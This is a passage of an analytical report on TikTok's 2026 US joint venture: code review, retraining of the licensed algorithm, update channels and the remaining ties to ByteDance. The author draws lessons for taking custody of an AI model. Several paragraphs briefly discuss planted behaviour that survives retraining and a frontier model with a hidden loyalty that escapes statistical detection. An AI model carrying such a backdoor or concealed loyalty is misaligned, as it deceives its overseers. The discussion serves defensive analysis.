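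The earlier plan would have left ByteDance as owner. TikTok set up a separate American unit, US Data Security (USDS), and had Oracle, an American cloud company, host its data and inspect its source code. TikTok called the plan Project Texas and said it had spent more than $2 billion on it. According to a TikTok letter described in Fortune (2024), a Treasury official said on a call in March 2023 that senior officials considered the draft agreement insufficient and wanted ByteDance to sell and the source code to move out of China.

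Ordinary office work also weakened the separation. Two former employees told Fortune (2024) that the American unit had its own copy of Lark, the company's chat system, in an Oracle data centre. Staff rarely used it because colleagues elsewhere could not access it. They used the version that ByteDance controlled in China instead, and one of the former employees said the unit's decisions had to go through that version. A custodian can expect the same problem if it isolates a network but its staff still depend on colleagues at the former owner.

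In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance until January 2025 to sell TikTok's American service or face a ban. TikTok sued, and the Justice Department defended the law with a declaration by David Newman, a senior national security official. XM's *US DOJ asks court to reject TikTok challenge to crackdown law* reports that ByteDance had told the government the source code contained two billion lines. Complete Music Update (2024) quotes Newman comparing this with 10 million lines for the video-call program Zoom and about 50 million for Windows. He added that Oracle had estimated it would take three years to review the code even if it never changed, and that ByteDance was changing it regularly.

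A careful reader working at the 100 lines an hour assumed earlier would need 20 million hours to read two billion lines, the equivalent of about 3,800 people working for three years. Oracle's estimate must have assumed mostly automated review or much less careful reading. Either way, ByteDance could have rewritten much of the code before the reviewers finished.

TikTok answered that nobody had ever substantiated the government's concerns. It also said the Justice Department had misdescribed the system, since the recommendation engine already ran on Oracle's servers in the United States and people there made the moderation decisions affecting American users. This addressed where the work was done, but Newman's estimate was about what the code did. The department acknowledged that it had no information that the Chinese government had obtained American users' data, but argued that it did not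 have to wait until that happened.

TikTok also argued that a quick sale was technically impossible. In its lawsuit, as the petitioners in a later case quote it in *Procedural Motions* (2026), TikTok said that a new team of engineers would need years to learn the code and would need ByteDance's software tools to keep the platform running. TikTok had reason to exaggerate because it was fighting a forced sale, but if the claim was even partly true, a new owner would still depend on ByteDance long after the transfer. The courts upheld the law, and the Supreme Court ruled on it in January 2025.

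### The joint venture of 2026

President Trump postponed enforcement five times. In a September 2025 order, he declared that a proposed sale would satisfy the law. According to the Republican Policy Committee, the order gave the American venture control over the operation of the algorithms, the code and content moderation, and placed American users' data in Oracle's cloud.

The sale closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati firm MGX each took 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's limit of 20%. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors were to get a further 30.1%, according to a staff memo reported in *TikTok agrees U.S. joint venture deal with Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX* (Ortutay, 2025). American directors hold a majority of the seven board seats. Under the plan described in *Larry Ellison's Oracle set to spearhead U.S. oversight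 of TikTok algorithm* (Fortune, 2025), ByteDance's one representative would not sit on the security committee.

ByteDance licenses the recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses which videos each person sees, to the venture instead of selling it. The venture undertook to "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on American users' data inside Oracle's cloud. Under the law, however, a sale must end any "operational relationship" with the former owner, including cooperation in running a recommendation algorithm. During the negotiations, a spokesperson for the House of Representatives' committee on China said that a shared algorithm would not comply. Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, notes that the result closely resembles a plan ByteDance had proposed years before.

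Oracle's role appears to have shrunk between the plan and the deal. In September 2025 a White House official said that Oracle would handle the retraining, application development and source review (Crouse, 2025, *Inside Oracle's Bid to Secure TikTok and Capture the AI Market*). In the January announcement, the venture does the retraining and Oracle will "assist" with the review. Oracle also owns 15% of the venture, so it would lose money if its review found a reason to suspend the service. A custodian should pay its auditors a fixed fee and give them no share in the system.

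ByteDance's own companies still manage e-commerce, advertising and marketing on TikTok's American service, and the service's compatibility with TikTok elsewhere. Some American employees therefore never joined the venture. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations* reports that they went to a separate ByteDance company.

### The company's account and the government's use of it

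The fullest official description of the safeguards is a March 2026 letter to the White House from the venture's own general counsel, AnnaLou Tirol. She wrote that the venture controls sensitive American data, that external ByteDance systems and staff may not directly access that data, and that outside specialists audit the security programme. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel relied on this letter in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), which concluded that a 2022 ban on TikTok on federal devices no longer applied. *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) then withdrew the government's guidance on the ban in August.

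Part of the legal reasoning was that ByteDance had not "developed" the American version, because the venture was retraining its most important component. That may be a sound reading of the statute, but it would be a poor rule for a custodian, because in the language-model experiments described in the previous section, planted behaviour often survived retraining by somebody else. The opinion also treats the former owner's minority stake as harmless because a minority shareholder cannot change the venture's security policy, but an implant in the code or model would not depend on shareholder voting power.

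### Senator Markey's objections

On 29 May 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat who had opposed the 2024 law as rushed, wrote to the venture and to Oracle. His letter to the venture (Markey (2026)) raises three objections to source review. Two billion lines of code are too many to check quickly. Reviewers would struggle to tell a tool for legitimate commercial promotion from one for propaganda, because both do the same thing to a video. Thorough review also delays updates. Markey suggests that if ByteDance hid a malicious change in an urgent security fix, the venture would have to either install the fix without reviewing it or leave its users exposed.

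The last objection applies to any custodian that still takes software from the outgoing controller, but it is weaker if the fixes arrive separately. A careful reader can read a 200-line fix in two hours, however large the program is. The objection holds when a fix comes bundled with thousands of unrelated changes, so a licence should require each security fix to come alone, with its source and an explanation. The custodian also has to know the program well enough to judge what those 200 lines will do, and TikTok said in its lawsuit that this knowledge takes years to acquire.

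Markey also asked what "retraining" means. The venture had not said whether it would retrain the whole recommendation system or only parts, on which data, or by when. It also had not said whether ByteDance had handed over one copy of the code or would keep supplying and supervising it. His office had asked Trump a similar question in an earlier letter. In his letter to Oracle (Markey (2026)), Markey complains that the company had refused repeated requests to brief his staff.

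He asked for written answers by 18 June. CNA's *US senator presses TikTok US joint venture and Oracle on user data* reports that the venture, Oracle and the White House did not immediately respond, and that Congress had held no hearings on the deal. The Justice Department's opinion appeared four weeks after the deadline and answers few of the questions. It gives no timetable for the retraining and does not list the licensed systems or mention the two billion lines.

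MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, add that the licence might forbid the venture to remove certain controls. They want the venture to publish the terms and let independent researchers test the service. A custodian should settle before signing whether it may remove such controls, since a right to inspect a system is of little use without a right to change it.

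### What a former employee alleges

Two shareholders in TikTok's competitors sued the government over the deal in March 2026, and a former ByteDance employee joined them under a pseudonym. Their amended petition, in *Procedural Motions*, alleges that the venture and ByteDance still share software, AI models and legal and personnel staff, and that the venture has too few engineers to run the app alone. The petition also alleges that the venture's data scientists need help from ByteDance staff, some in China, to write searches of American data, and often send the results back for testing.

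The petition also points out that Apple's and Google's app stores still named a ByteDance subsidiary as the publisher of the American app, which anyone can check. If the subsidiary also holds the publisher's account and signing keys, ByteDance can deliver software to American phones through an update channel of the kind described in the section on accounts. Neither retraining nor source review would close that channel.

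No court has tested these allegations. The former employee knows how the deal worked, but he also has reasons to attack it, because he lost his job and holds ByteDance stock that he says the deal made less valuable. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it was filed too late and that the petitioners were not harmed. The court could dismiss it on those grounds without ruling on the facts. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* shows that the judges referred the request to the panel that will hear the whole case, and that the case was still open in mid-November 2026.

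Other reporting supports some of the allegations. MeNow's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026) summarises a Politico investigation from October, which found that American employees still used Lark to work with ByteDance's international teams on new features and moderation. The investigation offered no evidence that Chinese authorities were obtaining American data or controlling recommendations.

### Which channels the TikTok package covers

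| Channel | What the package does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The venture retrains the algorithm on American data | How much of the system, from which starting weights, and by when |
| Code | The venture reviews it with Oracle's help | Most of two billion lines, later updates, and whether the app in use matches the reviewed source |
| Machines | American data and the algorithm sit in Oracle's cloud | Systems that ByteDance still runs for advertising and shopping |
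| Accounts and staff | ByteDance staff may not directly access protected data | Shared chat and staff, the app stores' publisher account, and data that employees pass on |

The package is strongest on machines. The venture did not inherit ByteDance's servers, so it avoids most of the firmware problem, although it has to trust Oracle. The package is weakest on isolation, which should come first. The venture got the algorithm from ByteDance and began the retraining and review only after the handover, as Quartz (2026) describes, and the service kept running throughout. Because it had so many users, neither the investors nor the government wanted it to go offline. A custodian of a popular AI model would face the same pressure, which is a reason to do as much of the checking as possible before the transfer date.

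### How a recommendation system differs from a frontier model

A recommendation system of this type selects a few hundred or thousand candidates from millions of videos, filters out those that break its rules, and ranks the rest. In a simplified form, the rank of video *v* for user *u* depends on

score(*u*, *v*) = Σ *wₖ* · *Pₖ*(*u*, *v*) + *b*(*v*),

where *Pₖ* is the predicted probability that the user will do something, such as finish the video or share it, and *wₖ* is the importance the company gives to that action. The term *b*(*v*) is a bonus or penalty for particular videos. A trained model supplies *Pₖ*. Engineers set *wₖ* and *b*, and write the filters.

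Retraining on American data changes only *Pₖ*. If ByteDance had left a penalty on videos about Tibet in *b* or in a filter, the retrained system would still apply it, and only somebody reading the code and its settings could find it. *Pₖ* itself may also keep some of the old algorithm's bias, because the American data record how people responded to videos that the old algorithm chose for them. If it rarely showed a subject, the new model would have few responses from which to learn that people like that subject. The venture could correct for this by showing a small share of videos at random and training on the responses.

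Slanted recommendations do leave a statistical trace. Suppose that videos on some subject should make up 1% of views, and manipulation raises this to 1.1%. To distinguish the two shares by three standard errors, researchers need about

*n* = 9 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001² ≈ 180,000

views in each of two comparable groups, or more if they take many views from the same person. On a service of TikTok's size that is a tiny sample. The harder part is finding a fair comparison, since American viewers may simply like different videos from viewers elsewhere. A frontier model with a narrow loyalty might misbehave in a single conversation, and no sample of ordinary traffic would be likely to include it.

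The systems differ just as much in what they can do. A recommendation system ranks videos that people have made. It cannot write code, use credentials or work out how to serve a former owner in a situation nobody foresaw, so a general loyalty makes no sense for it. Replacing it is also fairly cheap, because its new owner receives the most useful training data fresh every day and old data soon lose value. A custodian would have to assemble trillions of tokens and spend hundreds of millions of dollars to replace a frontier model.

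A frontier model is easier to cut off from its maker, however, because its weights are a finished set of files that keep working without updates. The custodian can copy them all once and close the connection. The TikTok venture accepted a continuing licence for an algorithm that ByteDance still owns, but a laboratory's successor would need such a licence only if it could not improve the model itself and wanted the former owner's next version.
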